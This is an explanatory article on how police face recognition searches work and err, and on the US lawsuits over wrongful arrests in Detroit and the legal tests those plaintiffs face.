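# Lawsuits over face recognition: wrongful arrests and the Clearview AI cases

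## How does a face search work, and how can it harm someone?

Face recognition software compares the face in one image with the faces in others. Police use it to identify strangers in security recordings, border agencies use it to check travellers, and phone makers use it in place of a password. Most people who sue over the technology do so because police arrested them after a search pointed to the wrong person, or because a company turned their photographs into searchable face data without asking. Detroit, whose police made several of the known mistaken arrests, has faced the best-known arrest suits. The best-known suits over face data have been against Clearview AI, an American company that sells police access to a vast collection of photographs from the internet. Most of the law is American, though authorities in Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia have also ruled on Clearview or on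 police use of the technology.

### From a photograph to a name

A police search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a faceprint, a list of numbers it can compare with other faceprints. Engineers call this a template, and courts also use the terms face vector and face geometry. Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that no standard governs the conversion. Each developer trains its own neural network and keeps the details as a trade secret.

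The software then compares the faceprint with those in a database, which may hold arrest photographs, driving-licence pictures or images from websites. It gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the highest-scoring faces in a candidate list. Some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, but no score on any of these scales gives the probability that two photographs show the same person. A score of 0.82, for example, does not mean an 82% chance of a match. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) makes this point in a guide to results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition.

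A human examiner then looks through the candidates, picks the face that seems to fit and passes the name to a detective as an investigative lead, which is a name worth checking but not itself evidence that the person committed the crime. A Detroit police employee testified that searches there could return as many as 500 candidates, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and its allies filed in an Ohio appeal in support of the accused man.

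The examiner is a fairly weak safeguard. The ACLU cites research by David White and colleagues in which people choosing from candidate lists made errors about half the time. It adds that people are poor at recognising faces from other racial groups, and that they tend to defer to a computer's ranking and assume the right face must be on the list. The ACLU is an advocate on this issue, but Patrick Grother of NIST, who is not, also rates humans below the algorithms at this task. Liguori (2026) recorded his view in *Benchmarking and Evaluation* after Grother gave a talk in June 2026.

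### Confirming an identity and searching for one

An automatic passport gate checks a traveller's claimed identity by comparing their live face with the photograph on the passport's chip. Testers call this one-to-one verification. A police search is one-to-many. Nobody has claimed an identity, so the software must compare the probe image with everyone in the database.

Small error rates add up when a search compares one face with many others. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people in a fraction *f* of comparisons, and the person in the probe image is not in a database of *N* people. The search avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons come out negative, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small.

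NIST gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats, using software that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five. With a million people in the database, the same formula gives a 63 percent chance of a false match in each search. Operators can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. The formula cannot predict how a particular product will behave, because some search algorithms keep their false alarms roughly level as the database grows.

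### Why the list always has a name on it

A system with a high threshold usually returns nothing when the person in the probe image is not in the database. Police systems have historically used no threshold. They return a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, whatever the scores. The right person will usually be among the eight if he or she is in the database, but otherwise all eight are wrong. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of such searches at 100 percent and notes that only a human investigation can clear the people on the list.

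In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches. The database includes the person they are looking for in 700 of them, and the software ranks that person first in 95 percent of those 700.

| Invented example | Searches | Top candidate right | Top candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True person in the database | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| True person absent | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 665 | 335 |

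A vendor could truthfully call this software 95 percent accurate even though a third of its top candidates are the wrong person. Better software would hardly help, because even if it never made a ranking error, the searches for people who aren't in the database would still produce 300 wrong names. The share of culprits who are in the database matters most, and a detective with a single blurred image cannot tell whether this culprit is one of them.

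The error rate also depends on what is counted. A list of 25 different people can contain at most one right answer, so 96 percent of the names on it are wrong even when the search succeeds. In 2020 Detroit's police chief estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if police used it by itself. His figure could be consistent with the much lower error rates in the test results below if it counts every wrong name on such a list.

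### How accurate the software is now

The leading algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. Grother and colleagues tracked the algorithms of one American developer, Rank One Computing (now ROC), in searches of 1.6 million people. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1 percent of searches, its 2018 algorithm missed 31 percent of the people it should have found, and its 2023 algorithm missed under 0.3 percent. According to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests*, NIST's August 2025 results showed that the company's newest algorithm failed to rank the right person first in just under 0.001 percent of searches, again among 1.6 million faces. NIST states its rates as fractions, so the true figure is probably about 0.1 percent, or one miss in a thousand.

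In the newest results, from August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, though it published no error rates. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a presentation by a scientist at ROC, compared the best algorithms of the previous three years with the best older ones on NIST's one-to-one tests. It found that accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged, while errors on border photographs had fallen by about a third.

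These figures describe searches in which the true person is in the database. In 2026, Liguori reported, Grother said that accuracy approaches 100 percent only when the algorithm is recent, the right person is in the database, the photograph is recent and unaltered, and there are no serious problems with angle or image quality. Footage from a shop's ceiling camera can fail the last condition.

Face recognition is less accurate on video, as NIST's tests show. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran new algorithms on footage that NIST had first used in 2015. The best miss rate fell from 24 to 3 percent in a sports arena and from 26 to 1 percent in a public space. On television footage of celebrities, whose heads are often turned well away from the camera, it fell from 62 percent but was still 20 percent, even though the database held only 935 people. In a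 separate test with long lenses, the software could still recognise people at 300 metres, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Low resolution, heavy video compression and motion blur also make recognition harder. So does the passage of time, especially for young people, and a photograph of a twelve-year-old is a poor guide to the same face at 22.

Blur and bad angles mainly cause misses, where the search fails to identify the right person. Whether they also cause more false matches depends on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers don't yet fully understand this. But if police get a list of candidates with no minimum similarity score, a poor image that pushes the right person down the ranking also moves somebody else up to first place.

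A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but also a look-alike. Grother and two colleagues put a photograph of one of them, Mei Ngan, among 12 million mugshots and searched with a picture of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. Her score was low, so a sensible threshold would probably have excluded her, but a search that always returns a fixed number of candidates would have listed her at the top.

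### Differences by race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST published a study of how face recognition errors vary between demographic groups, and lawyers have cited it ever since. It found more false matches among women than men, among East Asian and African people than among Europeans, and among the old and the very young. The differences varied greatly between algorithms, and some algorithms from Asian developers were exceptions. *The Washington Post* reported at the time that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the algorithm and the type of search.

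Some developers have narrowed the gaps since then, but the general pattern remains, and NIST now publishes summary measures of how unevenly each algorithm errs. In its current one-to-many tests, NIST searches a database of about 350,000 people, using high-quality photographs, and sorts the results by sex and region of birth. One algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Another algorithm's rate for every group was at most three times its rate for East European women. Part of the gap for East Asian women arises because the database holds over three times as many of them as East European women, which creates more chances of a false match. But when NIST adjusted for the size of each group, one algorithm still mismatched West African women about 60 times as often as East European women, and another did so about four times as often.

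False match rates vary even more when age is taken into account. In one-to-one comparisons with a single algorithm, they ranged from about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 to 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Miss rates vary far less. For one competitive American algorithm, Grother and colleagues report miss rates from 0.16 to 0.54 percent, depending on country of birth.

The ACLU blames the higher rate of false matches on photography that underexposes dark skin and on software trained mostly on white faces. NIST's evidence supports the training explanation but gives less support to the lighting one, because the gap in false matches appears even with good portraits, and underexposure mostly causes missed matches.

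These numbers have two limitations in an American arrest case. NIST's current one-to-many tests use country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and cover only people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, so they give no rate for Black Americans, though the 2019 study does. The current tests also measure false alarms with a threshold in place, whereas a list of fixed length has the same number of names whoever the suspect is. On such a list, the disparity presumably appears in how closely the wrong faces resemble the right one. False matches across sex or region of birth are some 10 to 100 times rarer than those within a group, so the person wrongly named will usually share the suspect's sex and broad appearance, which are the things a hurried examiner or witness would check. By April 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests that followed a false match,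 and in most of the known cases the person arrested was Black.

### Two harms, and the course of a lawsuit

In the arrest cases, the harm is misidentification. The software supplies a name, an examiner endorses it, and a detective treats it as more than a lead. The ACLU cites the case of a woman who spent five months in jail after a false match linked her to a bank fraud.

Being put in a database without consent is a different kind of harm, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. A company copies photographs from websites in bulk (known as scraping) and computes a faceprint from each. Clearview advertises more than 70 billion images. Everyone in the collection is then a possible candidate in every search. A faceprint is a string of numbers, but it isn't anonymous. According to Liguori's summary of Grother's talk, Grother warned that the conversion from photograph to faceprint can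 be reversed, which raises a privacy problem. The two harms are connected because a search can return only people who are already in the database.

Both kinds of suit follow the same steps in an American court. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff has not yet proved anything but can go on to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial, usually before a jury. The losing side can appeal to a higher court, which reviews the decision for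 legal error and hears no new witnesses.

The parties can settle at any stage, and a settlement normally leaves the legal question unanswered. In December 2024, Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested after a false match, was fighting a motion for summary judgment. The ACLU supported her in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). It counted three earlier wrongful-arrest suits that had settled after discovery, and told the judge that the ruling would probably be the first in the country to rest on a full record of evidence.

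## What must a wrongly arrested person prove in court?

A wrongly arrested person must usually prove that the police lacked probable cause, a reasonable ground for believing that this person had committed a crime. Most plaintiffs sue under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violated their constitutional rights, and they usually invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable seizure. An arrest made with probable cause does not violate that protection merely because the person is innocent. The plaintiff therefore has to challenge the evidence the police had, and even a perfect alibi may be useless if the police did not know about it.

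An innocent person's suit also tends to involve separate claims against different defendants, and each claim has its own legal test. Judge Alice Batchelder (2018) considered such a suit in *Bunkley v. City of Detroit*. A jury had wrongly convicted Derrick Bunkley of attempted murder. After his conviction was overturned, he sued four police officers for false arrest and for failing to stop it, an investigator for malicious prosecution, and the city for its own role.

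### Probable cause and the warrant

Judge Karen Nelson Moore (2010), in *Sykes v. Anderson*, set out the standard for a lawful arrest in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Officers need more than suspicion, but less evidence than would get a case to a jury. The court considers everything the officer knew at the time of the arrest and asks whether a prudent person would have believed that the suspect had committed an offence. The suspect's presence at the scene is not enough alone. Because the standard is so far below proof of guilt, police will lawfully arrest some innocent people.

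Detectives often ask a magistrate for a warrant before they make an arrest. They swear an affidavit describing the evidence, and the magistrate decides whether it shows probable cause, without hearing from the suspect. If the warrant looks valid, it is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. The detective who swore the affidavit can be a defendant even if other officers made the arrest, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), but the plaintiff must still overcome the defence that the warrant provides.

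One way is to show that the affidavit contained so little evidence that no officer could reasonably have thought it sufficient. The court considers only what is written within the document's "four corners", so it does not help to argue that a short drive to the suspect's house would have cleared her. The judge in *Woodruff* found no authority for a duty to keep investigating when the officer knew of no evidence of innocence. The other way is to show that the affidavit misled the magistrate.

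### When an affidavit misleads

The rule on misleading affidavits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a criminal case about a search. Two detectives had sworn that two people at Jerome Franks's workplace told them how he usually dressed. Franks wanted to call witnesses to prove that neither conversation had taken place. The Delaware courts refused because they did not allow any challenge to the truth of a warrant affidavit.

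The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the constitutional demand for probable cause would mean very little if an officer could deceive a magistrate and still use the warrant. Because officers rely on hearsay and informants and sometimes have to work fast, the justices did not require every statement in an affidavit to be correct. It is enough that the officer believed the statements or appropriately accepted them as true. A challenger must show a deliberate falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence, innocent mistakes and a private informant's lies are not enough. But the justices assumed that police cannot get around the rule by passing one officer's lie through a colleague who doesn't know it is false. That could matter if a police examiner knowingly overstates a face match to the detective who swears the affidavit.

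Courts later applied this rule in damages suits, to omissions as well as false statements. In *Sykes*, for example, two women who worked in a Detroit phone shop reported an armed robbery in 2002, and Sergeant Derrick Anderson came to believe that they and a colleague had staged it. He wrote in his warrant request that the security video showed the colleague tossing a bag of money under the table where the two women were hiding. The video did not show this, but it did show two men entering the shop behind the women, which Anderson left out. Both women went to jail before a Michigan court overturned their convictions. A federal jury awarded them more than $2.5 million. The Sixth Circuit upheld the findings of liability but sent the case back for the trial judge to explain why she had refused to reduce the damages.

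The appeals court reached that result by removing the false and misleading statements from the affidavit, adding the facts that Anderson had omitted, and asking whether the corrected version established probable cause. The only remaining evidence against Kimberly Sykes was that she had been present at a robbery.

In *Sykes*, the theory against the women rested partly on a casino's computer records, which showed that someone had used their colleague's player card to gamble heavily in the days after the robbery. The casino had warned in a letter sent with the records that they were not reliable evidence of who had gambled or how much. Moore counted that warning against Anderson. A detective who receives a face recognition result marked as an investigative lead only, and then presents it as an identification, seems to be in a similar position.

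### The test applied to a face match

Suppose a detective wants to arrest a man called Daniel Reed for stealing a camera. The case and the names are invented.

| What the detective swore | What the court reads after correction |
|---|---|
| Security video shows a man taking a $3,000 camera from a shop on 4 May. | Unchanged |
| Reed "was identified" as the thief by face recognition. | Reed "was one of many candidates from a blurred image". The software listed 60 people, with no minimum score, and an examiner chose him. |
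| Reed is about the same age and build as the thief. | Unchanged |
| Reed lives four miles from the shop. | Unchanged |

The corrected affidavit still shows that somebody committed a theft. Its only evidence against Reed is a resemblance, a general description that fits thousands of people, and an address in the same area. The thief may not be among the 60 candidates, and an examiner's choice from such a list is weak evidence. A court would probably call this only suspicion and hold that the warrant does not protect the detective.

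If a fifth line said that a shop assistant who saw the thief had picked Reed from a set of six photographs, the affidavit would probably show probable cause even with the second line corrected, because courts generally accept an eyewitness's identification unless the officer has reason to doubt it. The false statement would then be immaterial, and Reed would lose. But the assistant may have picked Reed largely because the search had put someone who looked like the thief among the photographs. The ACLU made this argument in *Woodruff*, but the judge did not rule on it because the plaintiff had declined to adopt it.

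A court would also have to correct the fifth line if the assistant had only watched the security video. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in *Williams v. City of Detroit* alleged this kind of omission.

This assumes that Reed can prove what the detective believed. If the detective honestly believed that the software makes positive identifications, then writing "was identified" was a mistake, perhaps a careless one, and the court leaves the affidavit as it is. To show what the detective knew, Reed's lawyers would look for training records, department rules and any warning printed on the search report. A plaintiff's claim may also rest mainly on omissions. Dillon, the plaintiff in a Florida case, lives more than 300 miles from the crime scene. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer treated his place on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification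 and kept evidence of his innocence out of the warrant application.

### Malicious prosecution

False arrest covers detention without proper legal process. Malicious prosecution covers what follows when officials wrongly set that process in motion, such as weeks in jail on a charge that should never have existed. In the Sixth Circuit the plaintiff must prove four things:

1. Someone began a criminal prosecution, and the defendant made, influenced or took part in the decision to prosecute.
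2. There was no probable cause for the prosecution.
3. The plaintiff lost some liberty because of the proceedings, beyond the arrest itself.
4. The case ended in the plaintiff's favour.

The first requirement is hard to meet because prosecutors, not detectives, decide whether to bring charges. According to Moore, the officer must have done something that aided that decision, and passive or neutral participation is not enough. Knowingly giving a prosecutor false information can meet that test if it was foreseeable that the prosecutor would rely on it. The last requirement is usually easier to meet in a mistaken-identity case. The Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. Clark* (2022) that the plaintiff need only show that the prosecution ended without a conviction, so dropped charges satisfy it.

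The Sixth Circuit does not require proof of malice for a federal malicious prosecution claim. Moore observed that several other federal appeals courts did, and that "unreasonable prosecutorial seizure" might be a better name for the claim. Michigan law does require malice, or some purpose other than bringing an offender to justice, so the state claim is harder to prove against a detective who sincerely believed the software.

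Probable cause defeats both the state and federal versions of the claim. But a magistrate's earlier finding of probable cause is not conclusive if the police obtained it with false information. In *Sykes*, a state judge found enough evidence to send the women to trial after an officer gave partly untrue testimony, and that finding did not block their suit.

### Qualified immunity

A plaintiff who can prove a constitutional violation may still recover nothing from the officer. Once the officer claims qualified immunity, the plaintiff has to show that the officer violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time. To show that the right was clearly established, the plaintiff normally needs an earlier decision on similar facts, clear enough that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have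 been free to consider this second requirement first. They can dismiss a claim for lack of precedent without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution, which leaves the next plaintiff without a precedent too.

New technology makes this worse for plaintiffs. The Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Woodruff* that the detective would probably have had immunity even if the use of face recognition had left the warrant without probable cause, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. But in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, in November 2026, another judge in the same circuit refused, at least for now, to grant a Kentucky detective immunity over an arrest that allegedly rested on a face match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

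Immunity gives much less protection to an officer who lied. Moore repeated an earlier ruling that falsifying facts to establish probable cause is "patently unconstitutional", and an officer doesn't need a precedent about face recognition to know that. The defence therefore matters most when the affidavit described the search fairly and the parties dispute whether the evidence was enough. It can also delay a case, because officers who are refused immunity can often appeal before trial, as they did in *Bunkley*.

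### Suing the city

A wrongly arrested person can sue the city that employs the police officer, and the city cannot claim qualified immunity. But a city is not liable under Section 1983 simply because its employee broke the law. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that the plaintiff must trace the violation to the city's own policy, or to a custom so settled that it works as one. Poor training can qualify, but under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) it must amount to deliberate indifference to people's rights. Plaintiffs usually show this with a pattern of similar violations that officials knew about and ignored.

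The women in *Sykes* sued Detroit partly because its police let the same person write and approve a warrant request. The trial judge dismissed their claims against the city before trial, but Moore pointed out that nobody else in the department had reviewed Anderson's misleading request before it went to the prosecutor.

Face recognition may give plaintiffs better evidence against a city, because its police department has to decide who may run searches and what officers may do with the results. The ACLU's complaint in *Williams* alleged that Detroit had begun using the technology without a policy on it or adequate training for detectives. In a Nevada case, an officer testified that the Reno police's custom and policy was to accept face matches from reputable businesses as identification. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*,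 the judge then let the plaintiff add the city as a defendant over its training. Later plaintiffs should also find it easier to show that a city knew of the danger, since they can point to the earlier arrests. But they will generally still need to prove an underlying constitutional violation. If the officers had probable cause, bad training alone doesn't give the plaintiff a Section 1983 claim.

### Race discrimination

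To win a claim under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, a wrongly arrested person must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) and explained in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that officials must have acted at least partly because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Neither the racial pattern in the known arrests nor the software's uneven error rate is enough to prove such a purpose. A police department that bought software to solve more crimes, knowing it made more errors with Black faces, would probably not have acted with a discriminatory purpose. Evidence that officers ran searches only when the suspect was Black would be stronger evidence of one.

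A wrongly arrested person can also sue under state civil rights law. Robert Williams relied on Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act, which forbids public bodies to deny people the full and equal enjoyment of public services because of race. His lawyers cited NIST's 2019 finding that two algorithms from Rank One Computing misidentified Black people at far higher rates than white people. Detroit's contractor recommended Rank One's software as one of two options. The parties settled in June 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, so the court never decided whether an uneven error rate violates the Michigan act.

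Even under a law that forbids discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory intent, a plaintiff would have to connect the general pattern to their own arrest. An average error rate cannot prove that a search for a white suspect, with an equally blurred image and the same examiner, would have given the correct result.

### Who bears the cost of an honest mistake?

One argument for these rules is that officers would hesitate to act on reasonable evidence if every mistaken arrest led to damages. Witnesses misremember, informants lie, and detectives often have to act before they can check everything. Another argument is that an officer who takes reasonable evidence to a magistrate has done what the Constitution encourages, so it would be odd to treat her like an officer who made up evidence. In *Franks* the Supreme Court accepted that the magistrate would be the suspect's only protection when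 police had merely been negligent in checking or recording facts.

That protection is weakest when the evidence comes from software. The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that a magistrate hears only one side, often in haste, and has no access to information that might contradict the officer. A magistrate who reads that software identified a suspect has no reason to ask how many other names the software returned. Software can't lie or be reckless, and the people relying on it can make mistakes without doing either. An examiner can carelessly choose the wrong face, a detective can believe the examiner, and a magistrate can sign the warrant. The innocent person then bears the harm. Because officers need not look for evidence of innocence, a detective who makes no inquiries can be safer from a lawsuit than one who makes them and ignores the answers.

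The argument for requiring proof of recklessness is also weaker in a damages suit than it was in *Franks*. The remedy in *Franks* was to exclude evidence from a criminal trial, which can let a guilty person go free. Compensating an innocent person does not carry that risk, though it costs money and may make officers more cautious. But the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable seizures, and a mistaken arrest can be reasonable, so legislators would probably have to create a right to compensation for every false match. The judge in *Woodruff* called the arrest troubling for many reasons but ruled that the plaintiff's arguments were not viable under current law.

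Some of this gap may close without new law. As more departments tell officers in writing that a face search produces only a lead, a detective who swears to an identification will find it harder to claim an honest mistake. These warnings will help wrongly arrested people less if an eyewitness picked them from a lineup after the search, because the detective can describe the software's role accurately and still have probable cause.

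## What happened in the Detroit cases?

At least three people have sued Detroit over arrests that followed a false match. Robert Williams and Michael Oliver settled, and Porcha Woodruff lost. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says police built all three cases the same way. A face search supplied a name, an officer placed that person's photograph among five others, a witness picked it, and a detective asked for an arrest warrant with no other evidence against that person.

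### Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief stole watches from a Shinola shop in downtown Detroit. A face search using a grainy still from the security footage returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams, who lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police arrested a man based on facial recognition* (2020).

Police then showed six photographs to someone who had watched the security video but had not been present at the theft, and that person picked Williams. His photograph was the one the search had produced, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The lineup therefore repeated the comparison the software had already made, using the same poor footage, instead of testing a witness's memory of a face, as a lineup should.

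Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Donald Bussa, the detective in charge, was on leave, so two colleagues questioned Williams, who denied the theft. According to the department, Bussa watched a recording of the interview when he came back, saw that Williams was not the thief and told the prosecutor straight away. The prosecutor's office dropped the case on 23 January.

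Williams sued Bussa, the city and its police chief in April 2021. According to his *First Amended Complaint*, Bussa never made even a basic check of where Williams had been during the theft, which would have shown that he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The complaint also quotes James Craig, a former police chief, who told the city's Board of Police Commissioners that Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Sloppiness alone would probably not have won the case, because a warrant protects an officer who has been careless. Williams's better argument was that Bussa had misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, such as that the person who identified Williams had never seen the thief in person.

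No judge ruled on that argument. The parties settled in June 2024, and Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city admitted no liability, but it accepted detailed rules for its police and four years of court enforcement. In June 2020, Williams had called on the police to scrap face recognition, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. When the settlement came, he welcomed the safeguards but told reporters he would still prefer the police not to use the technology at all.

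### Michael Oliver

Bussa was also the detective in Oliver's case, which began before the police arrested Williams. In May 2019 a thief snatched a phone, and the victim had footage of him. Bussa took a still from the footage, showing a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie. The image was distorted and did not clearly show the thief's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. A face recognition search returned Oliver as a possible match, and a witness picked him from six photographs. On 31 July 2019 police stopped him as he drove to work, and he spent more than two days in jail. Oliver has tattoos down both arms, which the ACLU lists among the visible differences between wrongly arrested people and the suspects in the images.

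Oliver sued Bussa and the city in state court in September 2020. His claims included false arrest, malicious prosecution, poor training and race discrimination. Besides money, he wanted the court to make officers disclose the images they searched with and the software's error rates, and to stop them from using software that worked worse for racial minorities. He also wanted his own pictures removed from the police database. The city moved the case to federal court. Judge Laurie Michelson, who later handled Williams's case too, kept the constitutional claims and sent the state-law claims back to state court, partly because she feared that trying them together would confuse a jury.

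In March 2023 the defendants asked Michelson to rule for them without a trial. They argued that a state judge had already found probable cause at an early hearing in the criminal case, so Oliver could not reopen the question. They also argued that the witness's pick was enough for probable cause, that Bussa had not knowingly told the magistrate anything false, and that Bussa had not made the arrest himself. The witness's pick was probably their best defence. The state judge's finding would have counted for less if Bussa had left important facts out of his evidence.

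Michelson never decided the motion. The two sides began settlement talks before another judge, and the defendants withdrew the motion in March 2024. Oliver received $110,000, and the court dismissed the case on 22 August 2024. By then the Williams settlement had introduced some of the disclosure Oliver had asked for.

### Porcha Woodruff

Woodruff's case is the only one of the three in which a judge ruled on the evidence. Judge Judith Levy's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025) describes the investigation at length.

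On 29 January 2023 a man reported that a gunman had stolen his car. He had spent several hours that day with a woman he did not know and suspected that she had drugged him. When he dropped her off, she got into another vehicle, and the gunman got out of it. The next day a woman handed in the victim's phone at a petrol station, where a security camera recorded her. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver (who shares a surname with the plaintiff in the earlier suit), sent stills from the recording for a face search.

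The search returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them to one lead, Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The image was not high-definition, and the woman in it wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The detective's lawyers said the examiner's FBI training had enabled him to narrow the list, but Levy found no evidence of how he had done it.

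Police also had a more promising way to find the woman. On the day of the search they arrested a man who was driving the stolen car. He recognised her in a picture and said they were friends on Facebook. He called her Trinidad, the name she had given the victim. Levy's account mentions no attempt to trace her through his Facebook friends before the police turned to a lineup.

The next day the victim looked at six photographs chosen by another detective, including an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff. He picked her, explaining that he had seen the woman in person for several hours before the robbery. The detective then wrote the warrant request, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

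Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her on 16 February. The detective realised as soon as she saw Woodruff that they had the wrong person. The detective said that she told her superior, who advised her to check Woodruff's alibi but not to press her too hard, and that she tried without success to reach the prosecutor's office. She also told the magistrate at Woodruff's first court hearing. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody at seven that evening and went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions until about three in the morning.

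Two days after the arrest, the detective asked for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. She swore that the records would probably provide useful evidence, but did not mention Woodruff's pregnancy or the large rose tattoo on her arm, which the suspect did not have. The detective said that she had wanted to clear Woodruff "even more". A judge signed the warrant, but police never used it. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 March because the victim had failed to appear in court, their office said, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

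### Why Woodruff lost

Woodruff sued in August 2023, as Michigan Public's *Third person sues Detroit Police over false arrest based on facial recognition* (2023) reported. In November 2024 the two sides agreed to drop the city from the case, which left the detective as the only defendant. Levy therefore did not have to consider whether Detroit had trained its officers badly or had a dangerous policy. The main question was whether the warrant protected the detective, and on 5 August 2025 Levy ruled that it did.

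Woodruff first argued that the affidavit was too weak to justify an arrest. Her lawyer, Ivan Land, said that police would have learned she was pregnant if they had visited her house or watched her car, but the four-corners rule allowed Levy to consider only the affidavit. The affidavit said that the victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, and Land did not explain why that was insufficient.

Land cited an earlier case, *Weser v. Goodson*, to argue that police lack probable cause if a minimal further investigation would have cleared the suspect. Levy pointed out that the sentence Land quoted came from the judges' summary of one side's argument, not from their ruling. The sentence was itself a quotation from *Kuehl v. Burtis*, a case from another circuit in which the officer had known of evidence of innocence and ignored it. As far as the evidence showed, the detective who sought Woodruff's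 arrest had not known that Woodruff was pregnant, so *Kuehl* did not oblige the detective to keep investigating.

Woodruff also argued that the affidavit had misled the magistrate by omitting three facts: the age of her mugshot, the tattoo on her arm, and her pregnancy. Another detective had put the lineup together, and Levy saw no sign that the defendant knew how old the mugshot was. Levy added that Woodruff had cited no case in which a court treated a photograph's age as essential information. The defendant did not learn about the pregnancy until after the arrest.

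The tattoo was the most serious of the three omissions. The detective had read a criminal record that mentioned a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and she had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy acknowledged that telling the magistrate might have been best practice. But the record did not describe the tattoo, which could have been too small to see, faded, or hidden. Levy concluded that leaving it out was at most negligent, which is not enough to support Woodruff's claim.

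One could object that a jury should have chosen between these explanations. The ACLU had asked Levy to let a jury decide whether there was probable cause if she did not rule for Woodruff, citing Sixth Circuit precedent that juries should normally decide this unless only one answer is reasonable. A jury trial would have helped Woodruff only if the jury had also found the detective reckless. A corrected affidavit that mentioned the tattoo would still have included the victim's identification of Woodruff, so a court could easily have found probable cause anyway.

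Woodruff's other claims also failed. She argued that the affidavit falsely named her as the woman who had committed the acts it described, but nothing showed that the detective knew this was wrong. Levy also rejected the argument that the woman in the video had done nothing criminal, because the affidavit gave reason to think she had helped the robber. The malicious prosecution claim failed partly because the detective tried to get Woodruff released after meeting her.

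The result does not mean that Williams would have lost in court. The victim in Woodruff's case had met the suspect, and the detective accurately reported the victim's choice. The witness in Williams's case had seen the thief only on video, which the magistrate allegedly did not know.

Land said he planned to appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides had not reached an agreement, according to Michigan Public (2025). In April 2026, the ACLU and its allies still cited Levy's decision without any appeal history in their Ohio brief, published by NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers. No Sixth Circuit decision was known as of December 2026.

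### Does the witness confirm the match?

The ACLU argued that a face search taints the lineup that follows it, so a witness who picks the person the search found confirms very little. Levy did not decide this argument, though it was the one that mattered most for future cases.

When police find a suspect through a face search, a witness who then picks him from a lineup of six photographs adds little to the evidence. The search selects people who resemble the culprit, so if it produces the wrong person, he will probably look more like the culprit than the other five do. A witness who picks him is responding to the same resemblance that the software detected. If police had instead found him because someone used a stolen bank card at his address, and he were innocent, he would have no particular reason to look like the thief, so the witness's pick would be separate evidence.

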